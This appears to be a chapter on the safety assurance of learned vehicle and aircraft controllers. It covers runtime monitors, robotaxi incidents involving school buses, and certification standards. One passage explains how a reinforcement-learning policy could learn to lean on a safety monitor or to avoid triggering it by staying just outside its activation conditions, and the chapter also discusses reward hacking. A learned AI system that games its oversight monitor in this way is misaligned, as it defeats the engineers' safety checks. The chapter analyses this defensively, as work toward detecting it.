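Suppose a fighter dives towards flat ground at 200 metres per second and an angle of 30 degrees. It takes 1 second to respond and loses 100 metres in that time. It then pulls up along a circular path with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. The radius of the circle is $200^2/40=1{,}000$ metres, so the aircraft loses another

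$$1{,}000\,(1-\cos30^\circ)\approx134\text{ metres}$$

With a buffer of 50 metres, the system must take over at a height of 284 metres. If it acts earlier, it interrupts safe flying. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* warns that false alarms and premature recoveries disrupt pilots and reduce their trust in the system.

The monitor does not depend on how the learned policy works, so engineers can analyse the monitor separately. This is a large advantage over trying to prove that a big network will never dive the aircraft into the ground. But the monitor protects only against the dangers in its specification, and it relies on a model of the aircraft and terrain that may be wrong. If the map omits a 60-metre mast, the recovery in the example could clear the mapped ground by 50 metres and still hit the mast. If damage limits the aircraft to half the assumed acceleration,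 it needs 368 metres to recover and crashes when the monitor takes over at 284 metres. A larger buffer would help in both cases but would cause more false alarms during low flying. The monitor also does not account for other aircraft, which separate systems such as ACAS X handle.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for an automatic ground-collision system, including conditions in which it must not activate:

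- during landing or aerial refuelling
- when the aircraft is too slow, or its nose is too high relative to the oncoming air
- when a subsystem that supports the recovery has failed

These exclusions make sense because a system that pulled up before every touchdown would make landing impossible, and a hard pull at low speed could cause a loss of control. But engineers have to turn each exclusion into a measurable condition, as they did for "on the ground" in the Airbus at Warsaw. Software that treated lowered landing gear as proof of a landing would not protect an aircraft flying toward a hill with its gear down.

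Another method restricts the controller gradually instead of waiting for the last moment. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* applies it to the X-62A, using what engineers call a control barrier function. In its simplest form, the software allows a command only if

$$\dot m\ge-\alpha m$$

where $m$ is the remaining safety margin, $\dot m$ is how fast it is changing, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the aircraft may use it up. With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, an aircraft 200 metres above its minimum height may descend at up to 100 metres per second. At 20 metres above the minimum, it may descend at only 10. An aircraft can't change its rate of descent instantly, so practical versions have to start limiting the descent earlier. They still depend on the engineers having included every important limit in $m$.

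A policy trained by reinforcement learning could learn to rely on the monitor or to avoid triggering it. If engineers train the policy with the monitor switched on and don't penalise recoveries, it may learn to dive steeply and let the monitor pull the aircraft out. If they do penalise recoveries, it may learn to avoid the penalty by flying just below the speed at which the monitor switches off. Engineers can check for this avoidance by measuring how much time the trained policy spends in conditions where the monitor is off.

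## What road fleets have shown after release

The X-62A flew with two pilots ready to take over, whereas a robotaxi drives with nobody at the wheel. A large fleet covers millions of miles a week, so it soon meets situations that its designers' rules and tests left out. Field records show some of the resulting mistakes, but usually with much less detail about the causes than a simulator gives. The fullest public record covers how Waymo's cars have behaved around school buses.

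An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on or off. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, but the rules for wider roads vary.

### From the first reports to the recall query

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and 11 November 2025 in which a Waymo car drove past a bus with its stop arm out, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, bus cameras recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports.

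The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, opened an inquiry into Waymo on 17 October after a media report of an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

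Waymo began installing a software fix on 5 November and told the Austin school district in a letter that day that updates were in place. The district replied that five of the 19 violations had happened after that letter. In one of them, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to Austin ISD (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined.

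On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It had already updated all of them by 17 November, so the recall mainly put the fault and its remedy on the public record. But the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026". Reuters doesn't explain why the query covers fewer vehicles than the recall did.

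### Reconciling the counts

| Source of the count | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 violations |
| Austin school district | August 2025 to late January 2026 | 23 violations |
| Atlanta Public Schools | May to 11 November 2025 | 6 violations |
| Atlanta Public Schools | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 violations |
| Waymo's recall report | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations |

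The January figures come from Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Waymo's number is lower than the districts' because it includes only citations that Waymo attributed to the recalled fault.

Austin's 19 violations are weak evidence of whether the fix worked, although news reports often mention the two together. The last one happened three days before the fix had reached every car, and some or all of the five cars that passed buses after Waymo's letter may still have been running the old software. The four violations that Austin added by late January are better evidence because they came after 14 November. One happened on 19 December, when every car had the fix.

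By late January the two districts had counted 32 violations, at most seven of them after the fix was complete. NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the fix must therefore depend largely on later incidents or on reports from elsewhere. The public can't check this, because NHTSA has kept the total confidential. The opening document lists eight citations from Austin but withholds the manufacturer's count, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post whose author read the document.

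The rate of violations may have fallen after the fix even if most of them came after it. For example, if NHTSA knew of 20 incidents in the 13 weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the following 36 weeks of school, the weekly rate would have fallen from about 1.5 to 0.8 while the fleet was growing, though the cars would still have been breaking the law almost every week.

Waymo's statement about citations has a similar weakness. A citation requires someone to record and report the violation. The first event that Waymo later traced to the recalled fault led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. The period since March also includes the summer holidays.

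### Two instructions about the same bus

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

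Of the four possible causes of the robotaxi's red-light violation, a specification gap best fits this account. The car had probably recognised the bus, because it had slowed or stopped for it. Nothing in the report suggests that a command was lost or a calculation failed. The car was following two instructions, to wait for the bus and to keep out of its way, and the software let the second override the first. The fix reversed this priority.

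The prediction was also wrong, since a bus loading children is not waiting for the car opposite to move. Retraining the predictor might have prevented these particular errors, but changing the priority is a more reliable fix because the car should then remain stopped even when the prediction is wrong.

The features for priority vehicles existed before August and had caused no known trouble of this kind. The new prediction method changed when they took effect. Engineers who tested the predictor only for forecast accuracy could have found an improvement and still missed this problem. A closed-loop test with a bus that stayed stopped for a minute would have been more likely to expose it, if the test failed any car that moved too soon. Waymo hasn't published which tests it ran, or which of these components it trained and which it wrote by hand.

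The recalled fault also can't explain every case. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025, but Atlanta's count begins in May. In October, the company gave a different explanation for the incident that prompted NHTSA's inquiry, saying the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). That would make the incident a perception error, or perhaps the result of a gap in the rule for what a car should do beside a school bus whose signals aren't visible.

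In early December, the Austin school district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for tests with two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Using several makes would help check whether bus recognition generalises across designs. It would be less useful for finding a conflict between priorities, which could arise with any bus.

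### The wrong answer on 12 January

An incident after the fix shows a different fault. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from video and describes its findings as preliminary.

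The car left after a person gave it false information, not because its software had determined that it was in the way. The remedy for the recalled fault could therefore have worked perfectly without preventing this violation. The immediate cause was human error, which is not among the four causes described for the red light.

But engineers also decided how the car should use the assistant's answer. Their procedure allowed a car to proceed after one mistaken reply, while the stop arms were still out. A stricter procedure could require a second opinion, or keep the car stopped whenever its own sensors detect an extended arm. Either change would delay the car if it had mistaken another vehicle for a school bus. Waymo's tests could not have revealed the problem if they assumed that assistants always answer correctly.

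It's unclear why the car queried the assistant. Its perception software may have produced an uncertain reading of the signals, or Waymo may have programmed the car to send a query whenever it stopped for a bus, as a precaution. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't describe what the assistant could see.

Six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria the car or an assistant uses to decide whether to proceed past a stopped school bus. A count of illegal passes combines all these kinds of failure, so it can keep rising after engineers have fixed one of them. The recall query will examine the causes of the later incidents as well as their number.

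Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo says it is confident it performs better than people around school buses, and this is plausible. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year by American drivers. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encounters. NHTSA asked Waymo for its own figure, but the company has said publicly only that its cars handle thousands of encounters a week. A low rate also wouldn't settle what the remedy should be, because the law requires every driver to stop.

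### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo refused to pause its service in Austin during school hours while engineers looked for the causes. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

Waymo responded differently in 2026, when some of its cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. It restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes, according to a recall report that NHTSA (2026) published in June. The report attributes the fault to the software "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. Only the first would be another wrong priority, since failing to recognise the zone would be a perception error.

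Another recall, in May, covered 3,791 vehicles and concerned flooded roads. A car could detect a flooded lane and slow down but fail to stop, so better detection alone might not have solved the problem. NHTSA (2026) describes operational changes on 20 April as an interim remedy.

Narrowing the operational design domain in this way works even while the cause of the problem is uncertain. But the company loses rides, and passengers may switch to cars with human drivers, which have their own risks. For school buses, the restriction would have covered about eight hours of each school day.

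### How slowly should a car pass a school?

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

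If these figures are right, the car's reaction was very good. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. But the comparison starts both drivers at the speed the car had already chosen, so it measures only how well they brake and doesn't test whether they should have been driving more slowly.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution", noting that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises NTSB's preliminary account, in which the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed quickly between her car and the one ahead. A careful driver might expect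 children to get out of cars in such a queue.

A small difference in speed could have mattered. Suppose the car had begun braking at the same distance from her and just as hard. It would have stopped before reaching her if its initial speed had been below

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx15.9\text{ miles per hour}$$

This is a rough estimate. A slower car would also have reached that point later, when the girl would have been somewhere else. The estimate still shows why a test that begins when a child appears can miss the most important decision.

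Nobody has published the speed Waymo intended its cars to drive beside a school drop-off queue. If its engineers intended 17 miles per hour and the car obeyed the speed limit, the software did what they wanted, and the dispute is about what the standard should be. If they intended a lower speed around children and the car didn't recognise the situation, there was a specification gap or a perception error. NHTSA plans to examine the car's intended behaviour near schools, which should help to distinguish these possibilities.

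### Rolling through stop signs on purpose

Tesla's recall of early 2022 is a clearer example of a company choosing behaviour that regulators rejected. The recall covered 53,822 cars with a test version of the company's Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system that requires constant human supervision. An optional function let a car roll through a four-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The function worked only if the car had detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was good enough, and every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

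Many human drivers roll through stop signs, and Tesla said it knew of no crashes caused by the function that let its cars do so. But state laws require a full stop. After meetings with NHTSA, the company agreed to disable the function with a software update.

The gap was between what the designers intended and what the law allowed. The car did what they had intended and specified, so an audit that compared the code with Tesla's own requirements would have found nothing wrong. Tesla could fix this simply by disabling the function, because it was a separate feature with explicit conditions. If a network had learned rolling stops from recordings of human drivers, engineers would have had to change the training data or the objective.

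NHTSA opened a broader inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. It began with 58 reports of traffic violations in which cars drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also gives the figure of 58. NHTSA linked the reports to 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December 2025 the agency had raised its count to about 80 and asked Tesla for more data.

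These reports don't point to a single cause. Some drivers said the car's screen showed the wrong state of the traffic light, which suggests a perception error. Several incidents happened at one junction in Maryland, and Tesla acted to address the problem there, so the software may have handled that layout badly. Neither pattern shows what the training objective rewarded. Supervision also makes the record harder to interpret, because an incident may go unreported if the driver brakes in time, and otherwise both the software and the driver have failed.

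### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

The robotaxi company Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some kinds of collision so that they would not block traffic. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

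According to Cruise's recall report, which covered 950 vehicles, the car wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software was designed to pull over after a side collision, but the car should have stayed where it was. Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise hired, found that a camera had briefly recorded the woman's legs, but the car had not correctly identified or located her.

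The crash therefore involved both a perception error and a rule that made the error much more harmful. Moving a car out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape. The designers needed a measurable condition for "safe to move" and used the type of collision. Like the Airbus's condition for "on the ground" at Warsaw, it suited ordinary cases and failed in an unusual one. A rule that kept the car still until it had confirmed where everyone was would have protected the woman even if the car misclassified the collision, but it would also leave more cars blocking junctions after trivial impacts.

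A collision test that ended at impact would have missed this failure. To find it, engineers would have had to continue the simulation with a person under the car and check what the car did next.

Blad notes that California soon suspended Cruise's driverless permits after deciding that its cars could not operate safely without a human driver. In 2024 NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. Readers of those reports would have learned that a car had hit a pedestrian, but not that its programmed response had worsened her injuries.

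### A good crash record and a broken rule

None of this contradicts the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared the fleet's 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year with human driving in the same cities. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer with suspected serious injuries. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the company was claiming a 91 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes.

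These differences are probably too large to be due to chance alone, though the figure for serious injuries comes from very few crashes. The researchers worked for the company whose cars they assessed, but NPR notes that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that the cars are safer. The peer-reviewed data end seven months before Waymo released the software it later recalled, so they cover only earlier versions and could not reflect a fault that appeared in August.

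Even an up-to-date crash rate would probably have missed the illegal passes. The two school districts recorded 32 of them by late January 2026, none of which led to a collision. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, 32 passes would be expected to cause 0.03 injuries, so the fleet could break the rule every week without a visible change in its crash statistics. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the passes were safe. If the passes were independent, the rule of three would exclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only a collision risk above about 9 per cent per pass.

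### What reaches the public record

Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, but not cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media, and much of the evidence from Austin comes from cameras the district had put on its buses. Los Angeles's school district told Blad it had no documented incidents. That could mean the cars behaved better there or that fewer people were recording them.

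The reporting rules can also change. According to School Bus Fleet, safety advocates argue that a federal decision to loosen crash reporting weakens accountability, while Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defends it on efficiency grounds. A fall in reported crashes after such a change wouldn't show that driving had improved.

Companies know much more than they publish. A recall report must describe the defect and the remedy, but it doesn't include the reward function, the imitation data or the tests that the software passed. Without those, outsiders can't compare the return for waiting behind a bus with the return for driving on. In the red-light example, that kind of comparison was the way to distinguish a faulty objective from a failure to generalise.

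NHTSA has asked Waymo for some of the missing evidence. For each incident, it requested a short explanation of the decision and video synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do. Those records could show whether a car that passed a bus after the fix had failed to see the stop arm, mispredicted what the bus would do, or followed a wrong answer from an assistant, but they might not show what the training had rewarded.

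## What must be shown before approval

An approval process lets regulators ask before release how a company's cars make decisions, rather than after a fleet breaks a rule. Traditional rules for safety-critical software focus on showing that the software meets its requirements. Several newer standards also require engineers to look for mistakes in the requirements themselves.

### Known and unknown hazards

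ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, deals with road hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. These hazards have two sources. A performance insufficiency means the system can't do what the specification requires, for example because low sun blinds a camera. An insufficiency of specification means the requirement itself is wrong or incomplete, as in the Tartu simulator, where the red-light penalty covered only one lane. Either may do no harm until a triggering condition occurs, such as an empty oncoming lane beside a red light.

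The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| Area | Example | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | The car follows a lorry on a dry motorway. | Check that this stays true after each change. |
| Known, hazardous | The car loses the lane markings in low sun. | Change the design or keep the car off the road in low sun. |
| Unknown, hazardous | The car pulls out in front of a motorcyclist riding between lanes, which nobody has tested. | Search for such cases in simulation and road trials. |
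| Unknown, not hazardous | The car meets a street parade for the first time and waits. | Add the scenario to the known ones when it turns up. |

Engineers aim to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can't measure the unknown area directly, but they can track how often they find new kinds of hazard. If they find 12 new kinds in one 100,000 km trial and none in the next, few probably remain on similar roads.

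Sorting the scenarios takes judgement, which can be wrong. Tesla knew its cars rolled through stop signs and considered this acceptable, but NHTSA disagreed.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to learned components. Engineers have to derive requirements for the network from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle, specify the training data, argue that the remaining errors are tolerable, and keep checking after release. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO may later turn into a full standard.

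UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard lists topics the case must cover but sets no pass mark. Companies must also track measurements that could prove the case wrong. For example, if the case assumes other drivers rarely have to brake hard when the car merges, the company must count how often they do. All three standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory.

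### The UN regulation

The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted a framework for automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). One of its two versions binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, while the other is a template that countries such as America and China may adopt through their own rules (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

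Despite the vote, the binding version is not yet law. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will then take effect, probably in late January 2027. In America, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked in January for views on the template, but Inside Global Tech found that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May.

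Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". They will have to submit a safety case, describe how the company manages safety, and report significant incidents after release. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass marks. Authorities will also audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios, which gives them a chance to find a missing one.

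### What would a careful driver do?

The phrase "competent and careful" needs its own specification. A British proposal of May 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase. They might compare the system with a model of a reference driver or check it against a list of behaviours. A later draft, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that neither approach is presumed better.

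In a case like the Santa Monica collision, in which a Waymo car struck a child, the result could depend on whether the car is compared with a modelled driver or checked against a list of behaviours. Waymo's car did well in the comparison, but an examiner using a list might have failed it for how fast it passed a queue of cars outside a school.

Britain prefers to specify how a vehicle should behave. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft statement of safety principles, sets the standard at "careful and competent human drivers". The department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The draft groups the behaviours under vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. Officials have also adapted the marking scheme that British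 driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its work on automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as an examiner.

The department assumes that vehicles which show these behaviours will make the roads safer overall. This is plausible, but the behaviours are a proxy for safety. A car could anticipate hazards well throughout its assessment and still crash too often in fog that the assessment never included. Demonstrating a low death rate before release would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so the law also requires ministers to assess the performance of the self-driving fleet every year.

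Ministers will use the statement to decide whether a vehicle can drive "safely and legally" without a human. The statement has no separate principle on explainability, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 9 September 2026 and that the government plans to lay the final text before Parliament in 2027.

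### Tracing aircraft code to its purpose

Aircraft software has had a stricter approval process for decades. Under DO-178C, the successor to the DO-178B guidelines that Rushby discussed, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones, write code for those, and test the code against them. They must also be able to trace each line of code back to a requirement, because a line without one may do something that nobody asked for.

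For the most critical software, engineers also measure which parts of the code their tests exercise. Suppose a program has a branch for landing with one engine, and no test enters it. Then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there. The check can therefore reveal gaps in the requirements as well as in the tests.

The same check reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The code is a short loop that multiplies and adds numbers, and processing a single camera image executes nearly all of it. The aircraft's behavior depends on the learned weights, and each weight may affect the response to thousands of situations. An engineer who traces the loop to the requirement "run the network" still can't trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "do not descend below the glide path".

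Even an unbroken chain extends only to the written requirements and can't show whether they are right. Levy and Perl, citing Rushby, note that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. An accident like the one at Warsaw would not count against that record, because the software did what its requirements specified. Aviation engineers check at an earlier stage, under a guideline called ARP4754, whether the requirements for the whole aircraft are correct and complete.

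### Rules for learned aircraft software

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a process called learning assurance in its 2024 concept paper, which adds steps for data, training and model verification to the usual development process. For a network that finds runways in camera images, engineers would specify which weather, lighting and runway types the images must include, show that the dataset contains them, and then test the trained network against the original requirements. Christensen and colleagues describe further objectives, including a numerical bound on how much worse the network may do on new data and evidence that it behaves stably throughout its operational design domain.

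An inspector can therefore compare the dataset with the requirement. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset of correct answers. Its nearest equivalents are the reward function, the simulator and the range of starting situations, and an inspector would need different methods to judge those. This is probably part of why the European documents leave reinforcement learning for later.

In November 2025 EASA turned much of the concept paper into a rulemaking proposal, which was open for comment until February 2026. EUROCAE and SAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint process standard for learned systems. In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap that separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing.

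| Document | State in late 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, not binding | Left for later | Excluded |
| EASA rulemaking proposal | No final rule appears to have followed | Left for later | Excluded |
| EUROCAE and SAE standard | Still "forthcoming" in August, according to Christensen and colleagues | Outside the planned first edition | Outside the planned first edition |
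| FAA roadmap | A plan, with no approval requirements | Not ruled out if the policy is fixed | Left until methods for fixed systems exist |

The EASA guidance also covers only systems that assist people or work with them, so it would exclude a policy that flew an aircraft unsupervised, even if engineers had trained it by imitation. Existing processes have worked for some learned systems up to level C. The scale runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety, and flight controls usually belong at A. For now, the practical option is runtime assurance, with the strictest checks applied to the simple backup controller.

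Low-criticality systems are an easier place to start. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring method for level D systems that don't learn in service. Reviewers and automated checks score development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management, and a weighted sum of these scores gives the overall confidence level. The paper tries the method on a network that identifies vehicles from the air.

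A weighted sum lets high scores make up for a low one, here as in a reward function. With equal weights, a system that scores 100 on three processes and 40 on managing updates gets 85, or "strong assurance", although nobody could be confident in its next version. In the trial system, the researchers found that update management lacked a structured process, and this only lowered the score. A minimum score for each process would prevent strong processes from making up for a weak one.

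### A safety case for changing lanes

Suppose a company wants approval for a learned policy that changes lanes on motorways in daylight. Its main claim is that the policy will cause at most one injury collision in 10 million lane changes. It supports this with an argument in three parts:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The objective ranks waiting above an unsafe lane change. | Calculated returns for pairs of drives, and ratings by people who did not design the reward |
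| The tests cover the situations the car will meet, and the policy passes them. | Scenarios from recorded traffic, failure search, closed-loop simulation and track tests |
| The company would notice a fault and switch off lane changes quickly. | Fleet logs, and a drill in which engineers insert a known fault and time the response |

An assessor can test the claim about the objective with arithmetic. If the reward gives 1 point for getting past a slow lorry and deducts 10,000 for an injury collision, changing lanes breaks even at one injury collision in 10,000 attempts, which is 1,000 times the claimed rate. The policy might still be safer than its reward requires, but the company could not use the reward as evidence of that. To correct this, the company could raise the penalty or forbid any lane change that leaves less than the minimum gap under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

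For the tests, the rule of three requires 30 million independent lane changes without an injury collision. A simulator can run that many, but they are useful evidence only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Suppose every simulated driver brakes when the car moves in ahead, but one in 1,000 real drivers speeds up to close the gap, and the car hits one in 100 of those. The simulator would never show these collisions. If they cause injuries, the true rate is one in 100,000 lane changes, 100 times the claimed maximum.

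Monitoring would catch this fault, but collisions could happen first. If 1,000 cars each change lanes 20 times a day, the fault would cause a collision about every five days. Logging how often other drivers speed up would reveal the problem sooner, but only if someone had thought to record it.

The claim about test coverage is the weakest of the three sub-claims, because an omission there is likely to recur in the other two. Engineers who forget that motorcyclists ride between lanes will probably leave them out of the reward, the test scenarios and the list of events to log. A rider who swerves and falls without touching the car might then not appear in the company's data. The three sub-claims therefore don't support the main claim independently, since one oversight can make them all fail. As a precaution, outside assessors can write their own list of hazards before they read the company's.

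### Keeping a record of the reward

Assessors can check an objective only if they have a complete written statement of it, and only one of the ten closely audited driving papers gave one. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard document for this purpose. Its six sections cover the system's details, what it optimises and why, whom it affects, how it works, how designers evaluated it, and how they will maintain it.

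Two lists in the report are especially useful for finding specification gaps. Performance metrics are the quantities in the reward, plus any others the designers used for tuning. Oversight metrics are quantities outside the reward that someone should still watch, and the designers must explain why they left them out. For the lane-change policy, performance metrics might include progress, collisions and comfort, and oversight metrics might include how often other drivers brake after a merge. NAVSIM measured driving direction but gave it no weight in the PDM score, and a report of this kind would have required its designers to explain why.

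Designers must also describe known cases of reward hacking in the same field and name the events that would make them revise the report. A changelog records each revision and what prompted it. If the company raised the collision penalty after a near miss, an assessor could read why and ask whether the new value had gone through the same tests as the old one.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, but they did not test whether writing such reports helps designers find faults. A report also can't list a failure that its writers never imagined, although it gives outsiders a better chance of noticing it.

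### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

Most of the new rules do not specify how rare failures must be. In April 2026 Levy and Perl proposed that a regulator first set a maximum failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of inputs over which it applies. The developer would then estimate the failure rate by sampling, without giving anyone access to the network's parameters.

Their example is an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians. The regulator divides the permitted risk among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

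$$\sum_i \omega_i\,\delta_i\le\delta$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the share of driving in which condition $i$ occurs, and $\delta_i$ is the failure rate allowed in that condition. If glare affects 5 per cent of driving and the failure rate allowed in glare is $10^{-8}$, glare accounts for $5\times10^{-10}$, half of a total allowance of $10^{-9}$.

The developer takes images in which the network has correctly found a pedestrian and makes thousands of slightly altered copies of each. For each copy, software records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. The software fits a normal distribution to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and calculates how often the network would choose a wrong answer. It then averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

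The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. To keep it below $t$ with a probability of error of at most $\alpha$, the number of images must satisfy

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

Levy and Perl use $\delta=10^{-9}$, borrowed from aviation, and 99 per cent confidence. The margin alone must therefore be at most $10^{-9}$, which requires about $2.3\times10^{18}$ images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. Simply counting failures and finding none would require about 4.6 billion independent samples, which is far more practical but still a lot.

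The assumption that the data follow a normal distribution is also hard to check. A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean, and 1,000 samples rarely contain anything beyond four, so a sample that looks normal is little evidence that the distribution is normal that far from the mean. In tests on the small ACAS Xu networks, the method's estimates were within 1 per cent of exact calculations, but this does not show that it can measure rates near one in a billion.

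The procedure also starts only from pedestrians the network has already detected, so it leaves out those the network misses. Because it tests only recognition, it would not have revealed the problem with Alpamayo, whose visual features contained clear information about obstacles that its planned paths ran into.

Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave a full trial on a real system for later. They concede that a badly chosen range of inputs would mean certifying a system "against a flawed metric". The more convincing part of their proposal is the regulator's duty to publish a number in advance, because people could then argue about the acceptable risk before knowing which company would pass.

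### Fixed tests or an argued case?

Regulators still disagree about how much to prescribe. The best argument for fixed tests is that the applicant doesn't choose them. A company that writes its own safety case selects the claims, the evidence and often the definition of "careful". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, records critics who said the British plans relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny. They compared the plans unfavourably with driver licensing and medicines regulation.

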